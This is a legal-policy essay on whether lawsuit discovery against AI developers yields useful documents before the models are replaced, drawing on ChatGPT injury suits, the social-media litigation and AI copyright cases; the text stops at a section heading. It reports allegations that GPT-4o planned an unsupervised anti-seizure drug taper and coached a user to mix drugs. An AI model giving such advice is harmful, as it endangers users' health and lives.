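# Litigation delay and the governance of fast-changing AI models

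## The objection that the documents arrive after the model has gone

In the United States, people who sue a company can make it hand over internal documents about the risks of its products. Some legal scholars hope such lawsuits will reveal facts about artificial intelligence (AI) that developers keep to themselves and no public authority yet collects. But lawsuits often run for years, while AI developers replace their leading models within months, so the documents may become public when hardly anyone still uses the model they describe. People disagree about whether documents released this late are useful to those who govern AI.

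A lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan was filed more than eight months after the AI model at issue was removed from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug. Her parents allege that the chatbot, running GPT-4o, at first recommended medical supervision and then drew up a plan to cut the dose from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days. They say no doctor approved the plan. The medical examiner estimated that she died on 12 February 2026 and gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, as it had announced two weeks before she died. Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 27 October, 257 days after the death. They have yet to prove any of this in court,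 and the medical examiner's findings do not by themselves show that the chatbot was to blame, as IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) pointed out.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model the company has since discontinued, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. He added that newer models are better at recognising when a situation needs urgent attention. This was a statement to the press, and OpenAI, which had not yet answered in court, may argue something quite different there.

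The company had given the same answer five months earlier. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died on 31 May 2025 after combining kratom (a herbal product with opioid-like effects), the prescription drug Xanax and alcohol. His parents allege that GPT-4o coached him to mix the drugs, and they sued on 12 May 2026. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reported Pusateri's reply that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. GPT-4o had indeed left ChatGPT by the day of the suit, but it had stayed in the app for more than eight months after Nelson's death, and Wan asked it about lamotrigine during that time.

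Part of the Wan family's case concerns a decision by OpenAI more than the behaviour of a model. According to EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice*, the family says OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5, a newer model, was safer in conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance, but kept GPT-4o available until the day after Wan died.

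### What discovery can bring out

A civil lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs (the people suing) set out what they think happened and which laws they think the defendant broke. At this point they mostly know only what outsiders can see. The defendant may ask the judge to dismiss the case or send it to another court. If the case survives, the parties go through discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The plaintiffs' lawyers can ask an AI developer for test results, emails and meeting minutes, and question its staff. The company can refuse a request only if it persuades the judge that the request goes too far.

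It can decline before that stage, and sometimes does. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, after long conversations with ChatGPT. He had posted videos of some of the chats, but he does not discuss the killing in any of the public material. Adams's estate says that OpenAI declined to give it the full chat history, according to CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role*. The estate also alleges that Altman personally overrode safety objections to release the product. Only OpenAI's records and staff can show whether anyone raised such objections and who dismissed them. A regulator would ordinarily learn of this only if a rule required the company to report it. Lawyers suing over a particular death have a reason to ask, and discovery gives them the power to get an answer.

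Judges commonly issue a protective order, which lets the parties exchange documents but keeps them from the public. A document may become public if a lawyer shows it to a jury at trial, or if a lawyer files it with the court in secret and the judge later unseals it. When many people bring similar suits, a single judge may manage them together before trial in a coordinated proceeding, which federal courts call multidistrict litigation (MDL) and California's courts call a JCCP. These proceedings often include a bellwether trial, an early trial of one case that lets both sides see how juries are likely to view the rest. The Wan suit joins a set of coordinated claims over GPT-4o.

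The disclosure lag is the time between a harm and the day when the public or a regulator can read internal documents about it. The response lag is the time from then until someone issues a binding rule or takes an enforcement action based on those documents.

### Sharkey's case for letting lawsuits do the work

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, gives the fullest argument for relying on lawsuits in the meantime. Products liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it also has an "information-forcing" role, making companies produce or reveal facts about risk that they would otherwise keep secret or never look for.

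Sharkey takes prescription drugs as her model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews clinical trials before a drug goes on sale, but trials cannot show how the drug will act in a much larger and more varied population. The manufacturer is in the best position to find out. Sharkey quotes the US Supreme Court, which observed that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers have better access to information about their own. A manufacturer that may have to pay for failing to warn of a hazard has a reason to keep looking for hazards. It reports what it finds to the FDA, which can then impose new requirements, so liability and regulation reinforce each other.

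AI has no equivalent of the FDA's review, and *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) describes a "transition period" in which legislators had yet to enact rules that would apply before release. Regulators who act too early may write bad rules because they don't know enough, but if they wait, people go unprotected. Sharkey proposes letting injured people sue in the meantime, so that their suits produce the knowledge regulators need to write good rules. She uses fracking as an example. When the technique was new, nobody knew enough about its effects on groundwater or health to design ideal rules in advance, and hasty ones might have hampered innovation. Liability allows courts and companies to try out ways of reducing the risk, and regulators can later make the best of them uniform. She finds AI in a similar state. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, remarked that the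 leading companies wanted regulation of large language models but had no good suggestions for how to do it.

Sharkey describes two mechanisms. The prospect of liability gives a company a reason to test its product, and this can work before any document becomes public. Lawsuits also provide facts to the people who write the rules. A long delay in disclosure mainly threatens the second mechanism.

The objection is stronger for AI than for Sharkey's examples, because a drug keeps its chemical formula for as long as it is on sale and fracking is recognisably the same process ten years on. A fact about either that takes six years to come out is still relevant to the drugs people take or the water they drink. To critics who say that AI systems change too much after release for products liability to cope, Sharkey replies that manufacturers have duties to test and to warn after a sale, so a developer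 cannot test a model once and ignore what follows. That seems right for a product that changes while it remains on the market, but a product that its maker withdraws and replaces is a harder case.

### The pace of replacement

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 (Fortune, 2025) and removed it from ChatGPT 21 months later. It had withdrawn the model once before, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after many of them complained, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

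Twenty-one months is long by recent standards. The table compares GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, using OpenAI's date for the first version of each. The last column covers the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

| Model | First version dated | Left ChatGPT | Time in ChatGPT | Last scheduled API shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 21 months | 14 January 2027 |
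| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 6 months | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 4 months | 1 April 2027 |

Each row is a model generation, a released model that replaces its developer's previous one in the same role. The lead among developers changes even more often. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps an index that combines many measures of what language models can do. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, led it for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus, from the rival developer Anthropic, overtook it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, the lead changed 17 times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the median stay at the top in that period was about seven weeks and the longest was a little over three months.

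The seven-week figure counts changes of leader across all developers. A model that loses first place to a rival is not necessarily withdrawn from sale, and it may well remain a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The figure therefore shows how quickly one leading model replaces another, but it is weak evidence of how long people go on using the old one.

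### What it means for a model to be gone

Three different events can lie behind the statement that a model is no longer there, and for GPT-4o they fell many months apart.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as OpenAI's main model in August 2025, five months before Wan's conversations about lamotrigine. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final withdrawal, it said that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That was probably more than a hundred thousand people, since OpenAI also says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week.

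OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer ChatGPT app for most people on 13 February 2026. Business, enterprise and education customers kept it inside Custom GPTs (chatbots that users configure for their own purposes) until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

When Wan's parents sued over a "discontinued" model, software companies could still build products on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. GPT-4o was gone from ChatGPT, but OpenAI retires the API versions one by one. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the removal of chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026 and the scheduled shutdown of the original May 2024 version on 23 October. The versions from August and November 2024 were still running on 18 November 2026, with shutdown scheduled for 14 January 2027, though they may behave differently from the one that was in ChatGPT.

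A model may remain in use after its shutdown date, since OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity for continued access. Withdrawing a model also doesn't mean deleting it. Legal Reader reported that Nelson's parents have asked the court to order the permanent destruction of GPT-4o, a request that makes sense only if OpenAI still has the model.

The event that makes a document stale depends on what its reader wants to do. An official who wants to protect ChatGPT's users has nothing left to recall once the model leaves the app. For people who use other companies' products built on the model, what matters is when the model leaves the API. Someone concerned with the dangers of the most capable systems may lose interest much earlier, when a stronger model appears.

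### The objection at full strength

OpenAI has said only that the model in question is gone, not that discovery is pointless. The general objection, which is serious, extends that reply to every suit over an AI model.

A critic can accept everything Sharkey says about drugs and still deny that it applies to AI models. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure lags by two years. At the median pace, about fifteen models would have successively led Epoch's index in that time. The documents would contain test scores, known faults and decisions about safeguards for a model that its developer replaced long ago. A regulator could not usefully order a recall or a warning label, and outside testers might be unable to run the model to check the documents. The developer would answer, perhaps truthfully, that it had fixed the fault. If the newest models are dangerous in different ways, rules based on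 the old documents could direct scarce attention to a past problem, which would be worse than having no documents.

Faster courts would not obviously solve this problem. In the Wan case, GPT-4o had been out of ChatGPT for 256 days when the parents sued. Even if OpenAI had handed over every relevant document that day, the documents would have described a model that ChatGPT no longer offered. Discovery cannot start before a suit does, and a family has to learn what happened, go through the chat records and find a lawyer before it can sue. Courts therefore cannot control some of the delay in disclosure, and that part alone may be too long for a model that stays in the app for four months.

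### A different complaint about slow courts

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, makes a related criticism that is easy to confuse with this one. He argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026) that the courts are too slow for AI, and he takes most of his evidence from copyright. The central copyright question, whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted text without permission, was already obvious in late 2022. By one count he cites, authors, publishers and others have since filed 105 copyright suits against AI companies, and the question remains largely open.

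His main example is the New York Times's 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. By May 2026 the docket, the court's list of filings and orders, had passed 1,300 entries with no resolution near. In the first months of 2026 the docket grew from entry 1,082, a request that Microsoft produce certain output logs, to entry 1,266, a letter about a protective order for an expert's testimony. Over roughly the same months, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

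The comparison matters to him because of what lawyers call reliance interests. The more money and work people have invested in an existing practice, the harder a judge finds it to declare that practice unlawful, and many of the open questions about AI could reasonably be decided either way. Delay has therefore "loaded the dice", in his phrase, for the developers. He points out that the one copyright ruling to produce major liability, in Bartz v. Anthropic, which ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, rested on a narrow theory of piracy and did not find training itself unlawful. Delay does not necessarily favour developers. In health care, uncertainty about liability may keep companies from using AI tools at all, in which case delay entrenches caution.

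Wilf-Townsend fears that a late ruling on training data will owe more to the size of the industry than to the merits. Such a ruling would still matter after a developer released its next model, because it would apply to that model too. The objection about documents is instead that facts lose their value once the model they describe is gone, however willing judges are to rule.

Documents can also change hands years before any ruling. In the New York Times case, the parties have fought over training data and the records of millions of users' conversations while the main legal question waits. Discovery sometimes contributes to the delay Wilf-Townsend complains of, because several courts have put off important legal questions until the parties can bring out more facts. A judge who followed his advice to weigh speed more heavily might give the industry a clear rule sooner but the public fewer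 documents. His article is good evidence that AI cases move slowly, but it does not settle whether the documents that come out of a slow case are worthless.

Defenders of discovery reply to the objection that documents arrive after the model has gone by arguing that internal documents also show what a company knew and how it makes decisions about safety. This includes its safety culture (the habits, incentives and lines of authority that determine how it treats warnings about risk). They argue that these facts may outlast any one model. They also argue that lawsuits against AI companies, including the ChatGPT injury cases, may bring documents out much faster than older lawsuits did.

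## Where the years go between a harm and a public document

The disclosure lag consists of several delays. People first have to notice that scattered injuries have a common cause. Somebody then has to investigate, sue, keep the case going, obtain the documents and make them public. A settlement can end the process at any point.

The litigation over social media and children's mental health went through all of these stages between 2021 and 2026. Families, school districts and state attorneys general sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the companies behind YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, alleging that they had designed their platforms to keep young people hooked. The companies deny that their platforms caused the harm. This litigation is probably a better guide to what an AI developer would face than the more famous tobacco and chemical cases, because the defendants are large technology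 firms with electronic records and plenty of money for lawyers.

### Before anyone sues

Slow or ambiguous injuries tend to go unrecognised for longest. A teenager's depression, for example, can have many causes, and her parents cannot see whether thousands of other users of the same app are also depressed. The company is better able to find out, because it has all users' complaints and usage data and can run surveys. It can also delay recognition by not studying the problem, keeping its findings to itself or quietly settling the first claims. Internal information normally stays private at this stage.

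In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal research from Meta (then called Facebook) that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left. Some of it suggested that Instagram made teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies feel worse. This leak was the first large release of internal documents in the affair, and no court was involved.

The states took about two more years to go from suspecting a pattern to filing a complaint. New Jersey had been co-leading a nationwide investigation of Meta since 2021, its attorney general said in the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026). The coalition sued on 24 October 2023, according to the state attorneys general and Meta's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). An investigation can take longer when the company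 resists requests for records or when the public office running it has few staff.

Attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, so they read some of Meta's internal records well before the public did, though they could not freely share what they learned. Ordinary families lack that power, and when they began suing in early 2022, they had to rely on what was already public, including Haugen's documents.

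A complaint is a public document, but a plaintiff who quotes a company's confidential records usually has to redact them at first. The states filed their complaint in October 2023 with much of its evidence redacted, and a version with most of the text restored followed in late November. The states alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of Instagram users under 13 since early 2019 and had disabled only a fraction of the accounts. The public could read this and other important internal evidence about a month after the suit began, more than two and a half years before any trial in the case. Another release, from New Mexico's separate complaint in January 2024, included a 2021 internal estimate that about 100,000 children a day were sexually harassed on Meta's platforms.

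When Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, redacted material became public by accident because reporters found that they could copy the text from beneath the black bars.

### Motions to dismiss and the choice of court

A company that moves to dismiss a case argues that the plaintiffs would lose even if everything they alleged were true. Some judges pause discovery until they rule on the motion, so a slow ruling delays everything after it. Both sides' filings at this stage are public, but they are mostly legal argument and seldom contain internal documents that the complaint did not already quote.

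The social media companies relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online platforms from claims over what their users post. Meta failed to get the states' case dismissed in 2024, and in June 2026 the judge denied it summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. Meta had also appealed on Section 230 grounds. On 10 August 2026, the appeals court dismissed that appeal and declined to stop the trial (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt*, 2026). The trial began eight days later, which suggests that a defendant with a plausible legal defense can keep using it until shortly before trial.

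The parties also argue over which court should hear a case. In October 2022 a panel of federal judges gathered the federal suits into a multidistrict litigation (MDL) under Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. Consolidation can save time because a company can produce its documents once for thousands of plaintiffs, who would otherwise each have to fight for them, but it can delay a plaintiff with a strong and simple case, who has to wait for the group. The MDL judge ordinarily has to send each case back to its original court for trial unless the parties agree to stay. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Case Management Order No. 10 Including Pretrial Order* (2024), Gonzalez Rogers gave the parties until 25 April 2024 to object to trial in her court and said she would treat silence as consent.

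Plaintiffs can avoid some of this delay by staying out of federal court. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) recounts that Tennessee took part in the states' joint investigation but sued in its own courts. New Mexico also sued in its own courts, about six weeks after the coalition filed, and its jury returned a verdict in March 2026, nearly five months before the coalition's trial began. The first verdict for an individual user also came that month, in a coordinated California state-court proceeding (JCCP) that now holds more than 3,300 suits. These are only a few cases, and the federal judge had far more parties to manage, but they suggest that the choice of court can make a difference of months.

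### Producing the documents and keeping them secret

The February 2024 order shows how long a judge expected a case of this size to take. She gave the parties until 20 December 2024 to finish fact discovery, which covers everything except expert evidence. Expert witnesses would submit reports and answer questions until April 2025. The lawyers would then argue until July about summary judgment and which experts the jury could hear. Jury selection would begin on 14 October 2025, twenty months after the order.

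Meanwhile the two sides would pick 24 test cases, half from individuals and half from school districts, and the judge would narrow these to ten. She warned that a large number of new suits could upset the timetable. By May 2026 the first federal test trial was set for 15 June, eight months later than planned, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

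Fact discovery went ahead in 2024 while Meta was still trying to get the states' case dismissed. Because the stages can overlap, adding up their usual lengths would overstate the total time.

Document production is slow partly because there is so much to read. The company's lawyers search the files for privileged material (confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice), which the company may withhold. Claiming privilege too broadly can delay a document's release for months while the parties argue about it. On the day the states settled with Meta, the judge raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Plaintiffs also cause delay by asking for more than they need or changing their case late. Atkins (2026), in *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight*, reported that YouTube,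 Snap and Meta wanted to exclude witnesses the school districts had named late for the next federal bellwether trial.

Both sides usually have reasons to accept a broad protective order. The company wants secrecy, and the plaintiffs' lawyers get the documents sooner if they don't contest each "confidential" label. The lawyers may not care much whether newspapers can read the documents, as long as they can use them in court. An outsider, often a news organisation, may have to ask the judge to unseal them.

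A document is harder to keep secret once a lawyer uses it to argue the merits of a case. In the federal courts of the western United States, a company generally has to show "compelling reasons" for keeping such a document secret, but only "good cause" if the lawyers filed it in a discovery dispute. Many documents therefore become public around summary judgment, when each side files its best evidence.

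The largest release of internal material before the trials came in November 2025, when the plaintiffs' brief against summary judgment became public. The brief quoted internal material from all four companies and described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs said Meta had buried the finding, while Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

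About five years passed between that study and its release. If discovery had kept to the judge's timetable, the plaintiffs' lawyers would have had the study by December 2024. Roughly four of the five years would then have passed before they received it, and it would have stayed secret for about one more year.

### Trial, and the settlements that prevent it

Two juries saw internal material from the companies in early 2026, and both returned verdicts in March. A Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive features that harmed a young woman known as KGM, and awarded about $6 million, as Associated Press' *Meta settles social media addiction case brought by rural Kentucky school district* (2026) reported. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated state law thousands of times, and penalties came to $375 million.

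The states' trial in Oakland opened on 18 August. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) reports that one internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had promoted in public. The figure mattered at trial because the states could compare it with what Mosseri had said. An outsider who saw the figure alone would have learned little from it. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to the company as a contractor from 2019 to 2021, also told the jury that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta disclosed.

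Meta and the states settled on 26 August, in the second week of a trial expected to last about six weeks. The judge approved the settlement the same day. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would probably have testified in the remaining weeks. The lawyers had been negotiating for more than two years, including throughout the later stages of discovery.

Most of the planned jury trials have been shortened or avoided in a similar way. The first federal bellwether trial, due in June, was to hear the case of Breathitt County, a small school district in Kentucky. The district had sought more than $60 million, and all four companies settled with it in May without disclosing the sums. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026) reported that public records later showed a total of $27 million. A settlement with a private family would not ordinarily leave such records.

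In Los Angeles, TikTok and Snap settled with KGM before her trial. A plaintiff known as RKC settled with three of the companies before a trial planned for August, then dropped the claims against Meta. The next trial combined the suits of two young people. By late October, TikTok and YouTube had settled with both plaintiffs, and Meta had settled with one, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026).

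A plaintiff who chooses to settle gets money without the risk of losing, but settlement can greatly reduce what the public learns. A company that knows which of its documents are most damaging can make its largest offers to the plaintiffs who are about to use them. Any documents the lawyers have not yet filed or shown to a jury may then stay under the protective order indefinitely.

Some settlements open records to the public, as in 1998, when the big American cigarette companies agreed to put millions of pages of internal documents online. Meta's settlement with the states is mostly about the future. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes an independent auditor who has broad access to the company's information and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The announcement lists many changes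 to the platforms but no public archive of the documents the states collected. State officials may therefore learn about new problems much sooner, while researchers and foreign regulators still cannot read much of the older evidence.

### What court statistics measure

In the year to 30 June 2026, the median civil case in US district courts took 6.9 months from filing until the court closed it, but cases that went to trial took a median of 33.7 months to get there, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). In the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco and Oakland, the figures were 7.0 and 29.9 months. The states' case against Meta was very large, yet it reached trial just under 34 months after they filed it, almost exactly the national median.

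The 6.9-month figure covers the time from when a plaintiff sues to when the court closes the case, not how long internal documents take to come out. A court can close a case before anybody produces a document, because the plaintiff gave up, the judge dismissed it or the parties settled. Cases over personal injuries and defective products, the kind most likely to require a search of a company's safety files, made up only about 9% of new civil filings. The figure also leaves out the time people spent working out what had harmed them before they sued. Closing a case doesn't release its documents, which may have come out long before, as the states' evidence did in November 2023, or may never come out.

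The median also changes for reasons unrelated to how quickly judges work. It was 22.5 months in the year to June 2025, more than three times the following year's figure. Courts closed 587,183 cases in the year to June 2025, up from about 395,000 the year before, and the number of civil cases more than three years old fell by about 137,000. They probably cleared one or more very large groups of old claims. Closing tens of thousands of old cases at once sharply raises the median age of closed cases, even though it reduces the backlog.

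The median time to trial is more relevant, but few cases reach trial. In the latest year, district courts completed 15 trials and closed 581 cases per judgeship, counting civil and criminal work together. The cases that reach trial are also unusual because the parties failed to settle.

The profile has no separate median for MDLs. The closest figure is the number of civil cases pending for more than three years, which fell from 261,163 (41.7% of the total) in June 2024 to 125,478 (26.2%) in June 2026. Many of these cases are in MDLs, but the profile does not give the number, and a case's age does not show whether its documents are public.

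Dates from a single proceeding are more informative. The social media MDL began in October 2022, and its first trial, on the states' claims, opened 46 months later. By mid-November 2026, after 49 months, no private plaintiff's case in it had reached a jury. But the public could read important parts of the evidence against Meta after 13 months and much more after 37, so using the trial date to estimate the disclosure lag would overstate it by years.

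### The wait between documents and rules

Faster discovery does not shorten the response lag, which was long in the case of Meta's treatment of American teenagers. In early August 2026, a judge in New Mexico ordered the company to pay a further $567 million and adopt safety measures, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Later that month, Meta's settlement with the other states set default limits on daily and overnight use. Both came almost five years after Haugen's documents appeared, but only nine months after the plaintiffs' brief.

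Both figures are correct, and the choice between them depends on which release seems decisive. It is also hard to show that any release caused a particular rule. In November 2024, well before the American trials, Australia's parliament voted to ban social media accounts for children under 16, and its members had many reasons for concern besides leaked research.

The table gives the main dates for four older industries.

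| Industry | Company knowledge | First suit | First important public documents | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1953 | 1954 | 1988 | 2009 |
| GM ignition switch | 2001 | 2011 | 2014 | 2014 |
| DuPont's PFOA | 1961 | 1999 | 2001 | 2024 |
| Prescription opioids | 1999 | 2001 | 2019 | 2012 |

The dates for company knowledge are the least certain. They mark an early internal warning that historians or investigators later found, and managers may not have understood the danger until after that warning. The dates in the other columns also depend on which event is counted. For tobacco, a trial first made important documents public in 1988, and the largest leak came in 1994. Congress required warning labels in the 1960s, but the table counts the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over cigarettes as the rule.

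Courts caused much more of the delay in some cases than in others. In tobacco, 34 of the 35 years between the early warning and the first important documents came after the first lawsuit. Cigarette companies fought every case at great expense, and most plaintiffs ran out of money or lost. With PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon, 38 of the 40 years passed before a West Virginia farmer sued over his dying cattle. His lawyer sent a large file of documents to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) less than two years later. Faster courts would have helped smokers a great deal, but they would have done little for the people whose drinking water DuPont had contaminated.

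General Motors (GM) fitted some of its cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while driving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The table dates the first suit to 2011, when the parents of Brooke Melton, who had died in a crash, brought the case that exposed the switch. GM had already settled claims over earlier crashes. The Meltons also settled, in September 2013, and the matter might have ended there if their lawyer had not found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. GM began a recall in February 2014. Many documents became public that spring, and by May GM had signed a binding order with the federal car-safety regulator.

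That response took months because the regulator already had the power to order recalls and the faulty switches were still on the road. The EPA also used existing powers fairly soon in the PFOA case, and DuPont agreed in 2005 to a settlement of about $16.5 million for failing to report what it knew. The EPA did not set a national limit on PFOA in drinking water until 2024. These two cases suggest that officials can act on documents within a few months or years if a law already covers the conduct. When they have to write a new rule, the response lag can be longer than the disclosure lag in a well-run lawsuit.

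Regulators do not always need internal documents to act. In 2012 the FDA required makers of long-acting opioids to fund training for doctors, based on the addiction and overdoses it could already see. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, had even pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading the public about the drug. West Virginia had sued Purdue in 2001 but settled in 2004, with the evidence still under seal. Large amounts of internal material became public only in 2019, after hundreds of thousands of Americans had died of opioid overdoses. Earlier release might have led regulators to do more.

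These four industries don't give an average delay for industry in general. A list of famous cases overrepresents long concealment, because people remember these cases for how long the companies kept dangerous secrets. A company is unlikely to become famous if it finds a fault, tells the regulator within a month and recalls the product, or if its files turn out, after years of discovery, to contain nothing remarkable. The list is also biased in the other direction, since nobody can include the cases in which the documents never came out. The four industries show how long the delay can last, but they are a poor basis for predicting the delay in a new lawsuit.

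## How fast lawsuits against AI companies have brought out internal documents

People have sued AI companies much sooner after a harm than smokers sued the cigarette makers or DuPont's neighbours sued DuPont. It is less clear whether internal documents reach the public faster once a suit has begun, because most of the AI cases are recent and some ended before outsiders could read many of the documents.

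Press coverage often fails to distinguish allegations from evidence. A complaint contains only allegations. Documents from discovery show what a company's staff wrote, but lawyers choose which passages to quote. A judge or jury makes a finding after hearing both sides. By early December 2026, many allegations in the ChatGPT injury cases were public but hardly any internal documents were, and no judge or jury had made a finding on whether ChatGPT caused a death.

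The table leaves out chat transcripts that families published themselves, because they show what a chatbot wrote and not what the company's staff knew.

| Case | Harm or conduct | Filed | First internal documents public | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Death, February 2024 | October 2024 | None reported | Settled, January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Death, April 2025 | August 2025 | None reported | Pending in San Francisco |
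| New York Times v. OpenAI | Training on news articles, before late 2022 | December 2023 | No clear date | No resolution near in May 2026 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Downloading pirated books, from 2021 | August 2024 | By June 2025 | Settled for $1.5 billion, September 2025 |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Downloading pirated books, from 2022 | July 2023 | January 2025 | Meta won on training, June 2025 |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Chatbots open to minors, 2024–25 | December 2023 | January 2026 (on chatbots) | Verdict against Meta, March 2026 |
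| Musk v. OpenAI | Move towards profit, from 2019 | February 2024 | March 2024 | Verdict for OpenAI, May 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Shooting, February 2026 | By May 2026 | Main record under seal | OpenAI's motions pending |

### From filing to documents

The copyright cases give the clearest measurements. Authors sued Meta in Kadrey v. Meta for using their books to train Llama, its family of language models. Court papers in which Meta employees discussed using LibGen, an online library of pirated books, became public in January 2025, 18 months after the suit was filed. Five months later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that training on these authors' books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. He left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated copies while downloading them, and *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the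 World, 2026) listed the case as still before him in March 2026.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, another suit by authors, internal documents came to light within ten months of filing. Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025 drew on the company's own records to describe how Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books. A judge's account of such records is much stronger evidence than a complaint. Alsup gave the $1.5 billion settlement preliminary approval in September, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025). Even after the settlement, the court unsealed thousands more pages in January 2026.

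Both companies had begun copying long before anyone sued, so the full lag from copying to disclosure was more than two years for Meta and about four for Anthropic. The social media cases took one month from the states' complaint to the first important evidence, but 37 months from the start of the MDL to the plaintiffs' brief. The copyright cases fall between those figures, so they don't show that courts handle AI companies' documents unusually quickly.

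Musk v. OpenAI appears to be the fastest case in the table only because OpenAI replied to the lawsuit by posting some of Elon Musk's old emails on its website. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued over its move away from being a nonprofit. The documents from discovery came out much later, and the private notes of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became central evidence at the trial. Musk's federal complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims. Just before the trial, the judge allowed him to drop all but two, according to Mediafax's *Musk renunță la acuzațiile de fraudă în procesul cu OpenAI*.

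Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict, and Musk said he would appeal. The trial therefore made a good deal of OpenAI's history public without any finding on whether the company had betrayed its original purpose.

### New Mexico and the chatbot documents

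New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's chatbots were new then and were not the reason for the suit. But discovery was still open when the chatbots became a concern, so the state could obtain documents about them without starting a new case.

Some of this material came out shortly before the trial. According to press reports in January 2026, a court filing by the state quoted internal messages from 2024 in which members of Meta's safety staff objected to letting minors have romantic conversations with the company's chatbots. Meta said the state had quoted the messages selectively.

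In February, journalists at the trial reported that an expert witness for the state had described a safety test that Meta ran in June 2025. The chatbots reportedly failed in most of the test conversations about child sexual exploitation. Meta reportedly answered that it had never released the product it was testing, and that the test was meant to find such problems. Without the test report itself, it is hard to know which system Meta tested or what it counted as a failure. The jury's verdict in March concerned Meta's social media platforms, not the chatbots.

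If the reports are right, the public learned of the test about eight months after Meta ran it, which is very quick for an internal safety test. A new lawsuit would be unlikely to reveal a test that quickly, because the state had already been suing Meta for 18 months when this one took place. The messages from 2024 took about two years to come out through the same lawsuit. A case already in discovery can obtain recent documents, which may be one of the few advantages of a slow case.

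### The New York Times case and the cost of thoroughness

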